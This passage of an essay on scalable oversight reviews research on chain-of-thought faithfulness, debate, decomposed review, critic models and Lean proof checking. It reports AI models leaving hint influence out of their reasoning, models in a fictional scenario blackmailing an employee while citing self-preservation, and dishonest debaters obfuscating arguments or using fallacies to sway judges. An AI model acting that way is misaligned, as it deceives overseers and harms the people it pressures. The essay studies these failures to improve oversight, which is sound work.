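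A model that ignores one false sentence may still be using the true sentences before it, so the test also does not support the title's implication that the text is decorative on easy tasks. The same caution applies to a finding by Du and colleagues. With its thinking mode on, a small model was likely to reach the right answer from the first step onwards in 61% of responses, up from 24% with the mode off. Du and colleagues describe such problems as effectively solved before the response begins, but each continuation included fresh reasoning, so the model may just have been reliable at working the problem out in writing.

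Written reasoning can also change what a model does. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers inserted text pointing to a different action from the one the model eventually took. The model switched its preferred action to the inserted one every time if it had been less than 70% committed to its original choice, and 62.5% of the time if it had been at least 95% committed.

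These results support reading chains of thought closely when a model could not do the task without them. There may be fewer such tasks as models do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Jia and Mu's largest models had only about 9 billion parameters, and tasks that are hard for them may be easy for a current model.

### Causes the text leaves out

Text can influence an answer without disclosing everything else that influenced it. Jia and Mu say they tested only whether the text affects the answer, not whether it reflects the model's internal computation. Barez and colleagues require both. They call a chain of thought faithful if its steps influence the answer, the answer depends on those steps, and no important cause is left out. They add that the reasoning should be sound, which is odd because, as they partly concede, an accurate account of a model's bad reasoning would be faithful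 but unsound.

Researchers usually test whether written reasoning leaves out a cause of the answer by planting one in the prompt. Barez and colleagues describe experiments by Yanda Chen and others in which the planted cause was a suggested answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and other researchers have warned that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness. But the problem also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) mentions models that answer "yes" when asked whether X is greater than Y, also answer "yes" when asked whether Y is greater than X, and give reasoning to support each answer.

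Macar and colleagues studied how a hint influences a chain of thought that never mentions it. They used 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)" made a model more likely to choose that wrong answer. For each question, they found a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the question without the hint, along with longer and longer portions of that chain of thought, and let it continue.

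The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually. Some rise was inevitable because all these texts ended at the hinted answer, but a single bad step would have caused a sudden jump. The hint seems to have influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. A reader looking for the faulty step might not find one, and could not notice doubts the model would otherwise have expressed.

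A chain of thought can also state a motive that had little to do with the decision. Macar and colleagues examined a fictional scenario in which AI models blackmail an employee. Some of the models wrote that their own survival came first, but removing such statements hardly changed how often they chose blackmail. Sentences in which the models planned the blackmail had more influence. The researchers argue that this challenges the idea that self-preservation drives the behaviour. The result shows that the written statements did not drive it, but a model could still act on a motive without writing it down.

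Despite such findings, many researchers rely on chains of thought as explanations. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers about chains of thought from 2024 and 2025, and found that 21.7% had methods or safety arguments that depended on the text reflecting the model's computation. Among medical papers, 14 of 35 did. They still recommend using the text for communication and monitoring, but testing its faithfulness before treating it as an explanation.

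*Position* (2026), a paper on training language models for self-consistency, describes a test that requires very little reading. The tester changes the factor in the prompt that the chain of thought presents as decisive, then checks whether the model's behaviour changes as the reasoning implies. If the chain of thought attributes the loan approval to three years in one job, the bank can change the three years to one and run the model again. It can also run the model without the manager's note. Comparing the decisions before and after a change puts almost no load on memory, but someone has to suspect that the note mattered before they would think to remove it.

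## Dividing the reasoning into parts a person can check

The mistake in the twelve-step loan reasoning is easy to see when the relevant lines are side by side. One step lists the debts as $10,000, a later one corrects them to $16,000, and a third still uses $10,000 to conclude that they are under the limit. Readers miss the mistake because other steps separate these lines. Decomposition removes those steps by giving each person a smaller question and only the material needed to answer it.

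Whether reviewers catch the error depends on how the reasoning is divided. If twelve reviewers get one step each, the reviewer of step 11 confirms that $10,000 is less than $15,000, the other eleven find nothing wrong, and the faulty argument passes. A better split would give one reviewer every line about debts, another every line about the job, and a third the task of applying the bank's rules to what they report. The first reviewer would compare a handful of lines and report debts of $16,000, and the third would refuse the loan. None of them would have much to remember, but whoever planned the split would have to anticipate that a figure might change partway through.

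### Small questions, large answers

*Factored cognition* is the idea of breaking thinking into small pieces that are easier to check and to automate. Ought (2020), a non-profit research lab, ran an early experiment on it. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed *iterated amplification*, which uses the idea to train AI on tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which a person answers questions with a model's help, and the model then learns to imitate the person and model working together. The person then uses the improved model as their helper, and the cycle repeats.

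Suppose the person always splits a question into four. In the first round, they combine four answers from the original model. In the second, each of the four answers comes from a model trained to imitate what the person did in the first, so the person's answer approximates one built from 16 smaller answers. In the third round it approximates one built from 64, though the person still combines only four at a time. This works only if the model imitates well, because any mistakes it learns in one round carry into the answers the person receives in the next. Christiano and colleagues tested the training on algorithmic problems, so their results don't show how well people can split up messier questions.

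*Recursive summarisation* applies the same idea to long texts. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise short sections of a novel, then to summarise those summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. People could judge the results quickly without having read the books. The final summaries were as good as human ones for about 5% of books, but GPT-3 was weak by current standards, so that figure is a poor guide to what the method can do now.

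A more lasting problem is that someone who checks a summary only against the summaries it was made from can't notice what they all left out. If the summary of a novel's third chapter omits a forged will, every later summary may accurately reflect its sources, and the final one may still miss the point of the plot.

In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner. The debaters can keep narrowing the dispute until what remains is small enough to check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One model writes a large change to a program, and the other claims that a certain function returns the wrong value. The first defends the function by tracing through it. The second disputes one line of the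 trace, which relies on a library (ready-made code), and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the live system runs a different version of the library. The person then only has to look up the version, without understanding the rest of the program.

Debaters can use an exact procedure to narrow some disputes to a single step. Suppose two debaters agree on the inputs to a 64-step calculation but disagree about the result. Each states the value after step 32. If the values differ, the disagreement began in the first half, and if they match, it began in the second. The debaters repeat this with the half where it began. After six rounds, they reach a single step where they agree on the input but not the output, and the person checks that step.

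*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies this kind of saving in general. It defines *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits of a debate that a judge must inspect to decide a yes-or-no problem correctly. It concludes that even complex tasks may need very little human judgement. But bits are an imperfect measure of human effort, because a person can rarely understand one line of an argument without knowing what it refers to.

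### Sixty-four checks

Now suppose there is no debate and people check all 64 steps. If they get each one right 99% of the time, the compounding-error formula gives a probability of 0.99⁶⁴, or about 0.53, that every check is right. Splitting the work does not change this by itself, but it makes second opinions cheap, because a new reviewer has to read only one step. The majority of three reviewers is right about a step if all three are right or exactly two are:

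0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 ≈ 0.9997

Over 64 steps, that gives 0.9997⁶⁴, or about 0.98. The price is 192 checks instead of 64.

The calculation assumes that reviewers make their mistakes independently. They won't if they all learned the same wrong rule, or if a step misleads all of them. In the next table, each reviewer is still 99% reliable, but on some steps all three are wrong together.

| Share of a reviewer's mistakes that all three make together | Probability that the majority is right on all 64 steps |
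|---|---|
| None | 0.98 |
| One in ten | 0.92 |
| Half | 0.72 |
| All | 0.53 |

When reviewers share half their mistakes, adding more reviewers hardly helps. Even a thousand would get all 64 steps right only about 73% of the time.

If rejecting one step is enough to reject an argument, reviewers' mistakes also do more harm to sound arguments than to flawed ones. A sound argument passes only if nobody wrongly rejects any of its 64 steps. An argument with one bad step fails as long as the reviewer of that step catches the error, which happens 99% of the time. The reviewers in the loan example were much less useful because no individual step contained the fault.

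Real reviewers seem to make the same mistakes. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), three to five people answered each question in several sets. On one set about detecting deception, individuals were right 73.3% of the time, and so was the majority. If their mistakes had been independent, the majority would have been right at least 82% of the time. However, that set had only 60 questions, and voting helped on other sets. On questions about long texts, it raised accuracy from 51.5% to 61.1%.

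Splitting a review into layers also has to be compared with simply asking more people. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, had 32 graduates work through exam questions. Some answered directly, some compared two other people's answers, and some compared two critiques of those answers. In mathematics, accuracy was 66.3% for answering directly, 82.5% for comparing answers and 90.6% for comparing critiques.

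People at the upper levels could draw on more of other people's work, so Wen and colleagues also took majority votes that required about the same total effort. In mathematics, the votes were 81.8% accurate when taken among direct answers and 86.6% accurate when taken among comparisons of answers. In the other four subjects, comparing critiques beat the better of the two votes by at most 1.6 percentage points, or one question in 64. When a small AI model wrote the answers and critiques, adding a third level slightly lowered people's accuracy, from 56.3% to 54.7% in mathematics and from 67.2% to 64.1% in English.

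### Film reviews, one step at a time

Ought tested whether people who each see one step can jointly judge an argument. An expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false. One such claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert backed the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against them.

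Some judges decided whether the quotations supported a subclaim, and others decided whether the subclaims, if true, supported the main claim. None of the judges saw the review. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

The analysis covered 49 claims, 24 of them true, with an average of 4.2 steps each. Judges who saw only a claim could not tell whether it was true. With the steps, Ought accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, so it classified 69% correctly. That figure is probably too high, because Ought chose the pass mark after seeing the data, and three other settings gave 55% to 67%. A simpler version, with quotations but no subclaims, did about as well, at 65%. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that people can judge arguments from fragments, but hardly any evidence that adding more layers helps.

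The judges were far less than 99% reliable. They disagreed widely about the same steps and tended to believe what they read, even when it was false. Ought examined nine false claims that passed under a looser pass mark. In eight of them, judges had not noticed that key evidence was missing. Park and colleagues found the same weakness in readers of AI explanations.

One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. Its two subclaims were that the review emphasised the film's politics and that the reviewer was excited the film was spreading. Both fit the claim, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic view of history rather than its political statement. The second expert couldn't point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations, and no quotation can show that something is absent from the review. Ought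 suggests letting the second expert write objections as well.

In other cases, the evidence was spread too widely across the review for a short quotation to convey it. In two quotations, the critic called a group of activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which made it plausible that they were still at high school, though remarks elsewhere in the review suggested that they were older. True claims had the same problem. A critic can make it clear over a paragraph that a film is good without saying so in any one sentence, and a judge who sees only a few short quotations may reasonably remain unconvinced.

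### Checking an AI's answer in parts

Later experiments tested whether dividing a question helps people who already have an AI's answer. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025), 233 people judged ten factual claims, each made of several smaller ones. For example, checking a claim about a trade agreement meant checking whether the agreement was a treaty, whether its purpose was to extend the trading system to services, and whether every member of the World Trade Organization had joined it. The AI's advice was right on seven claims and wrong on three.

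| What people did | Accuracy on all ten claims | Accuracy when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the claim as a whole | 71% | 34% |
| Judged it as a whole, then saw the AI's answer to each part | 67% | 24% |
| Judged each part themselves | 66% | 34% |
| Judged each part and rated each document | 62% | 32% |

Working through the parts did not change average accuracy over the three misleading claims (the last column), although He and colleagues conclude that it helps when the AI's advice is misleading. Accuracy rose from 9% to 26% on one claim but fell from 33% to 15% on another. The comparison with the second row is more encouraging, because seeing the AI's reasoning in parts made people more likely to accept bad advice, and having them judge the parts themselves seems to have reversed this effect.

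Each person had to answer every part, so the division gave them more work. Those who also rated the documents reported significantly higher mental demand than the other groups. A long series of small questions can be tiring even though each one is easier to answer.

Xu and colleagues divided the work between people and GPT-5-mini. The model split each question into about nine subtasks, answered them all, and sent people the roughly one-fifth it was least confident about. It then combined the answers. On the questions the model was least confident about, this method was more accurate than unaided people by 10 percentage points for factual searches, 18 for very hard academic questions and 25 for questions about long texts. It was 41.7 points less accurate for graduate-level science and equally accurate for three sets of questions about deception.

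There were only 122 of these questions across eight sets, so any one of the figures could be far off. The largest gain also owes little to human checking, because people received only 0.5% of the subtasks about long texts. (The paper contradicts itself about whether they could see the model's own answers to the subtasks.)

The deception result is the most instructive because its cause is clear. People had to decide whether an AI in a conversation was behaving suspiciously. GPT-5-mini split the conversations into subtasks by subject, such as gardening advice, and none was about deception. Everyone could have answered their subtasks correctly without learning anything about the original question. Xu and colleagues recommend instructions that keep the purpose of the evaluation in view when a model divides the work.

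### Whole debates, read from start to finish

In the latest human experiments on debate, judges read a short exchange in full and choose a side. These experiments test whether hearing two sides helps people, but not whether reducing the dispute to one checkable step does.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged factual claims before and after an exchange with either two AI debaters or one AI consultant, which argued for a side chosen at random. Over 448 sessions of each kind, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with the consultant. People who began with the right answer kept it only 49.3% of the time when the consultant argued against it and nobody defended it.

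*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern with 507 people and unfamiliar topics such as the history of supersonic airliners. About half the participants started with a false belief about their topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, while a single consultant made no significant difference. The improvement is large, but the final accuracy is not much better than tossing a coin and comes from a group of only about 90 people.

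Carro and colleagues also combined people's verdicts into group votes. With simple voting, groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debates and 62.5% after them. Giving confident votes more weight raised those figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, the latter being the highest accuracy of any method with human judges. Most of the improvement came from the debates, since individuals in the same data were right 61.3% of the time after a debate. Simple voting added only about one point to that, and weighted voting about four. Simple voting among three judges with independent mistakes would have reached about 67%. Discussing the case in groups did not improve accuracy.

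In both studies, the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, whereas a real assistant would normally recommend the answer it had reached. *Confirmation bias* (2025) uses this more realistic arrangement, called open consultancy, as its baseline. With an accurate model, none of the aids it tested gave human judges an overall advantage over open consultancy. The researchers also knew of no published test in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model. Debate may still be valuable when the consultant can't be trusted, the case that matters most for safety, but its lead over a consultant assigned a random answer is weak evidence that it would beat ordinary advice.

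The way debaters argue can also sway judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and picked the culprit. In most versions of the debates, one side used jargon, longer arguments, fallacies or an early point meant to anchor the judge. Together, these tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right, though no single tactic had a statistically significant effect.

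The experiment probably overstates the danger. Liu and colleagues kept only versions that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so no opponent pointed out the fallacies, and debate relies mainly on opponents to do that. Rhetoric should also matter less when a dispute narrows to something a person can look up, such as which version of a library is running.

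Stronger debaters may still be harder to judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites 2025 work by Joshua Engels and others that modelled oversight as four games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but the rate fell in all four games as the overseen system became stronger.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes an experiment to measure how much of any benefit comes from dividing the work. One group would review an argument in a single pass. A second would check it piece by piece with a fixed set of evidence, and a third would also check it piece by piece but could ask for more evidence. Every group would have the same total time, including the time spent choosing questions. Counting that time matters because a method that makes each check easy may only shift the effort to deciding what to check.

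### Faults that lie between the parts

Code reviews provide some evidence on whether faults are harder to find when they span distant places. In one defect from Baum and colleagues' experiment, the code for rearranging columns was supposed to pass on a column's old position and then its new one, but it passed them in the opposite order. Neither the line that passed the positions nor the code that received them looked wrong by itself, so a reviewer had to compare the two.

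In the small code change, 38 of the 50 developers found this defect. Only 9 of 25 found a swap of the same kind when it was in the first large change they reviewed, and 10 of 25 did when it was in the second, so fatigue is unlikely to explain the lower detection rate in large changes. The comparison was no more complicated in the large change, but much more code surrounded it.

Working memory correlated with finding spread-out defects at 0.24. Time spent on the review was a better predictor, at 0.44, so taking more time may have compensated for some of the load on memory.

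The results don't establish that reviewers' ability to find spread-out defects declines the most as code gets longer. Baum and colleagues compared small and large changes using only defects with swapped values, and made no matching comparison for local defects. They also found no reliable sign of a steeper decline among developers with less working memory. Long reviews may have reduced reviewers' motivation as well as overloading them.

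The swapped positions show the risk of dividing a review at convenient boundaries. If a team divides it by file, the two halves of the defect may go to different people, and then neither will find it, however careful they are or however much they can remember. A reviewer who gets both halves and little else has nearly the same task as the developers with the small change. The team can arrange this if it knows which parts depend on each other. Programming tools can often list these dependencies for code, but few chains of thought come with such a list.

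Better boundaries do not help with the indivisible problems that Halford studied. Suppose a bank's model counts late payments heavily only when income is low, debts are high and the job is recent. Four reviewers can each confirm one of these facts about an applicant. But the person who combines their reports has to judge whether the model treats the combination sensibly. That requires relating five variables, the four facts and the decision, which is one more than most people can manage. That person may feel well supported by the reports but still has to solve the hardest part of the original problem.

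### When nobody can find the flaw

Narrowing a dispute requires someone who knows where to look. In the halving procedure, an honest debater has done the calculation and knows the right value after step 32. Many arguments have no such values, which leads to the *obfuscated arguments problem*: a dishonest debater can break an easy question into subclaims so hard that an honest opponent can't find the false one, even if both know there is one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that this happened in experiments Beth Barnes reported in 2020, without anyone trying to produce it.

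Suppose an argument has 64 subclaims, one of them is false, and nobody can tell which. The honest debater must challenge one and has a 1 in 64 chance of choosing the false one. If the debater chooses a true one, the judge examines it, finds it true, and awards the debate to the wrong side. A better memory would not help, because the judge assessed that subclaim correctly.

One earlier solution made the debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. For a program, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works, and debate would be much less efficient. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead propose *prover-estimator debate*, which changes what the honest side has to do. One model, the prover, divides the claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true but does not have to say which one is false. The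 prover then has to pick a wrong probability and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. If neither side can find a flaw, the estimator wins.

Suppose the estimator gives each of the 64 subclaims a probability of 98%. If the subclaims are independent and the argument needs all of them, its chance of being sound is 0.98⁶⁴, or about 27%. To defend the argument, the prover would have to show that the estimate for a particular subclaim is too low. It has no reliable way to do that if it has hidden a flaw that even it can't locate.

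Honest provers can lose in the same way. If the correct probability for every subclaim were 99.9%, the argument would have a 94% chance of being sound, so a difference of less than two points per subclaim decides the outcome. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee that an honest prover can win applies only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities have little effect on the conclusion. A case for a program can be stable if it rests on many overlapping tests, because no one test matters much. A chain of 64 steps that must all hold is much less stable.

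An honest estimator does not need stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that it can win on average against a dishonest prover with a comparable amount of computing, so the method errs towards rejecting sound arguments. (An earlier version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly, and the version of July 2026 corrects this.)

The theorem concerns what the two models can do, and it assumes the person answers the small questions at the end correctly. But Ought's judges disagreed widely about steps that consisted of one subclaim and a few quotations. A debate that ends with a person judging a step like these would still need several reviewers, and would still fail if they all overlooked the same thing.

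## Passing the checking to tools

A running list of current values beside the loan reasoning would show debts of $16,000 at step 11, making the old figure much easier to spot. The reader would have less to remember but would still have to do all the judging. Other tools select which reasoning a person sees, or mark the steps that look wrong. A *proof checker* is a program that mechanically confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from the rules, so the person doesn't have to check any steps.

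### Displays that organise a trace

After surveying nine users, Chen and colleagues built ReasonDiag, a tool that shows a reasoning trace as diagrams. A language model splits the trace into sentences, labels each one by its role, such as planning or computing, and identifies the earlier sentences it relies on. The reader sees a row of circles, one per step, with red arcs running from each suspected error to the later steps it affects. Clicking a suspect step shows its premises.

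This could help a lot with the loan reasoning, because the line about debts would appear next to step 11 and the reader would not have to remember where it was. But the model selects which line to show. If it links step 11 to step 1 instead of the correction in step 3, the mistake will look well supported.

Sixteen people tried ReasonDiag in sessions of about 50 minutes. One, a mathematics student, worked with a 97-step trace. She started at the final answer, followed the red path back, and found a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the tool 6.25 on average for locating wrong steps and 6.00 for judging whether an answer was right.

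Chen and colleagues say that ReasonDiag works better than reading plain text alone, but their study had no group that read plain text, and ratings don't measure how many errors people found. The researchers had also just walked everyone through the tool, which may have raised the ratings. Zhou and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that layout can help, because students checked the same reasoning more accurately in interactive layouts.

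A diagram can also be hard to follow. One participant complained that nobody could tell which step connected to which once many lines crossed. Another said that finding the cause of an error still took a "fair amount of reasoning" after the tool had pointed out the error.

*REASONINGLENS* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar tool that groups steps into larger blocks, such as breaking down the problem or checking a result. The reader can open a block to see the details. With the best of five models, the tool gave the right label to about 80% of the blocks it located correctly. This score was calculated automatically, using reference labels that another model wrote and people reviewed. Zhang and colleagues did not test any readers, so the score measures how accurate the outline is but not whether it helps anyone. A wrong label could do harm if a reader skipped a block marked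 as routine that contained the correction to the debts.

### Choosing what reaches the reviewer

Even a well-organised trace takes time to read, and some people have too many to read. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) considers a submarine technician who operates the combat systems and also has to review an AI system's findings about a network of nearly a thousand devices. Many alerts are trivial, such as a notice about old printer firmware, and a technician who sees enough of these stops paying attention. Security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and considered 83% of them false, according to 2023 figures from the security company Vectra AI that the paper cites.

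The usual remedy is to send people only the riskiest cases. Conklin and colleagues would also consider how busy the person is, which they estimate from data the submarine already records. For example, their rules set the workload to high if the crew is tracking more than 15 other vessels or the submarine has manoeuvred at least three times in the past hour. When the workload is high, the system handles more of the low-value alerts itself. When communications are open and an attack is more likely, it sends more alerts to the technician. Workload and the risk of attack can move in opposite directions, so the system estimates them separately.

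The system would either handle each trace automatically, show the technician its riskiest step, ask for a check of the whole trace, or pass it to experts on shore if the submarine can contact them.

Conklin and colleagues propose this system but do not test it. Their central hypothesis is that data about the surroundings predict how well people review, and they say the thresholds need calibrating against real reviews. The estimate also applies to the whole room, so it can't distinguish a technician with an excellent memory from a colleague who has been awake all night.

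The option to show only one step is the most doubtful part of the design. A technician would mostly see a single step when busy, and that step can look right even when the argument is wrong, as step 11 does in the loan reasoning. The system also has to find the riskiest step, and the language models that Du and colleagues tested were poor at a similar task, finding the steps that had affected an answer.

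Conklin and colleagues include two sensible safeguards. The system would keep every trace it handled automatically so that somebody could audit it later, and it would periodically require the technician to review traces it would otherwise have hidden. These reviews would also show how often the system hides something important, which nobody could learn from the displayed alerts.

### Critics that flag errors

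A *critic model* is an AI model that looks for errors in another model's output or reasoning. ReasonDiag looks for such errors using language models and other software. It searches the web for evidence about factual claims, and flags a claim if the sources conflict or it finds no evidence. To test the logic of a step, a language model translates the step and its premises into formulas, and a program called a solver checks whether they are consistent. ReasonDiag flags a step that relies on an unstated assumption, even if the assumption is harmless.

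Chen and colleagues tested ReasonDiag's flags on 13 traces in which people had labelled 1,171 checkable sentences. On average, ReasonDiag flagged 80.1% of the errors in a trace, but only 30.6% of its flags were right. When asked only whether each sentence contained an error, GPT-5 flagged 65.8% of the errors, and 43.2% of its flags were right.

At those rates, in a trace with ten errors, ReasonDiag would flag eight errors and about 18 correct sentences, while GPT-5 would flag six or seven errors and about nine correct sentences. Chen and colleagues prefer the longer list because a reader can dismiss a false flag but may never find an error that wasn't flagged. This is reasonable if readers check all 26 flags, but people who learn that most flags are false may start ignoring them.

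False flags cause somewhat less work than their number suggests. Almost half of them came from earlier false flags, because the software also flags steps that depend on a flagged one. In the longest trace, with 154 checkable sentences, only about one flag in twenty was right, mainly because the software had misjudged one early statement. A reader who traced the flags back to that statement could dismiss most of them at once.

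The labels also include errors that the model later corrected. Finding these errors does little to help a reader judge whether the final answer is right.

ReasoningLens did much better on its own test of 130 cases. Zhang and colleagues made the cases by having GPT-5.4 plant errors in traces that had seemed error-free, and people then checked the results. The table gives the scores for the best of the five models they tried.

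| Type of problem | Share of problems flagged | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe content | 97.0% | 100.0% |
| Needless repetition | 88.3% | 85.8% |
| Broken formal rules, such as arithmetic | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| Wrong knowledge | 66.7% | 63.6% |
| Faulty logic | 48.2% | 80.4% |
| All types | 79.7% | 85.1% |

The overall score obscures how often the models missed faulty logic, the result that matters most for long reasoning. Faulty logic includes internal contradictions, such as using the old figure for debts after correcting it. The best of the five models missed more than half the problems of this type, and the weakest missed about three-quarters. Needless repetition was much easier to detect, but it wastes the reader's time without making the answer wrong.

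In one example of a knowledge error, the problem is to find the probability that three random points on a circle form an acute triangle. The planted error gives the probability that all three points lie on one half of the circle as 3/8 instead of 3/4. The arithmetic that follows is correct, so a critic or a person has to know the formula or derive it to catch the error.

ReasonDiag and ReasoningLens found about the same share of errors. The large difference in their false flags may come mostly from how they were tested. Zhang and colleagues' reviewers threw out ambiguous cases, whereas Chen and colleagues used whatever errors the models had made. A bank that wanted to use a critic to check reasoning about real loans would learn more from Chen and colleagues' messier test.

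All these scores measure software working alone. To find out what a critic adds, researchers would have to give the same traces to people with and without its flags and count the errors each group finds, which neither study did. The flags could make people worse at noticing the errors a critic misses, because an unflagged step may look as if it has passed the check. In a study by He and colleagues, people who saw an AI's answers to the parts of a claim similarly became more willing to accept its bad advice.

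### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

Nobody could check this proof by reading it, because one reading at ten seconds a line would take almost 24 years of full-time work. Yet *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by Lean's users and the maintainers of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, certified the proof as correct the next day.

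A formal proof breaks an argument into steps that each follow from a fixed rule. A proof checker compares each step with the rule and accepts or rejects it, without having to know any number theory or judge whether the step is plausible. Human working memory therefore doesn't limit how many steps can be checked, and the last million checks are as reliable as the first because the checker doesn't tire.

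Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one checker, run on computers at the University of Waterloo, found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and proved statements on which the main theorems depend. A person who made one mistake per million of these would have about a 23% chance of checking them all without a mistake.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein's computers took five hours to run six checkers on it, and all six accepted it. This version is less than 0.5% as long as the original, but reading it once at ten seconds a line would still take more than five working weeks.

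Mathematicians are still working to understand the argument, which is a separate job from checking it. Rubinstein wrote a guide to the proof for the zeta function with help from three AI systems. The second version, from 22 November, has 265 pages and reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims in classical terms, without proving any of them outright. Mathematicians therefore knew that the hypothesis was true before they had a complete proof they could read.

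### What was left for people to check

A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes the theorem written in the file, but somebody has to make sure that this theorem is the Riemann hypothesis. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a guide on a personal website, reproduces everything a person has to read for this: 19 lines of statements and a short list of axioms. They cover the Riemann hypothesis and its generalised version. In ordinary notation, the line about the zeta function says that for every complex number *s*:

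if *ζ*(*s*) = 0, *s* is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, and *s* ≠ 1, then the real part of *s* is ½

The line is short enough to hold in mind, but understanding each part takes some knowledge. The zeta function is zero at every negative even number, so without the condition that excludes these numbers, −2 would be a counterexample.

The condition *s* ≠ 1 is there because a function in Lean must have a value everywhere. The zeta function has no value at 1, so Mathlib gives it one, about −0.977. Two mathematicians pointed out that an early formal version of the hypothesis lacked this condition. If the arbitrary value had been 0, the formal statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. The value is not 0, so the condition makes no difference.

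A mistake that makes a statement false is the less dangerous kind, because a working checker will not accept a proof of that statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives the example of a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that does not exclude zero. The theorem says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. If zero is allowed, the statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

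A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it may be easy to prove. If the line about the zeta function covered only numbers with a real part greater than 1, it would be true but almost worthless, since the function has no zeros there. A checker would accept the proof, and only a reader who understood the line would notice the problem.

People had good reason to trust the statement. Loeffler and Stoll had published a formal version of it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) more than a year before the proof, so nobody had written it to suit the proof. Volunteers did the rest of the work, including Andrew Sutherland of MIT, whose results appear in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

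| What people had to check | What could have been wrong | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| The statement | It could say less than the Riemann hypothesis | Experts in Lean and number theory vetted Mathlib's version |
| The definitions | "Zeta" could refer to some other function | Sutherland confirmed that the Mathlib files matched the official ones exactly |
| The link between proof and statement | The proof could establish a different theorem | Two programs compared it with a separate file containing only the statement |
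| The axioms | The code could assume what it was supposed to prove | Rubinstein and Sutherland listed the axioms and found only Lean's three standard ones |
| The checker | A bug could let a false proof through | Volunteers ran several checkers, written in different programming languages |

An axiom is a statement accepted without proof. Anyone can add one to a Lean file, so someone who added the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom could "prove" it in one line. Lean's three standard axioms are general principles, such as the rule that two statements are equal if each implies the other.

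The original proof and the shorter one use different versions of Mathlib. Sutherland found that the main definitions were the same in both versions but that some of the definitions they depend on were different, and nobody had formally checked that the two versions were equivalent. This leaves a small question about the definitions, but it does not cast doubt on the original proof, because people had checked the version of Mathlib it uses.

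### When the definitions are long

The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because Mathlib already had the definitions. Xena describes two statements whose definitions Mathlib lacks. The formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of new code. In October 2026, the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Xena reports not having met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most irregular groups.

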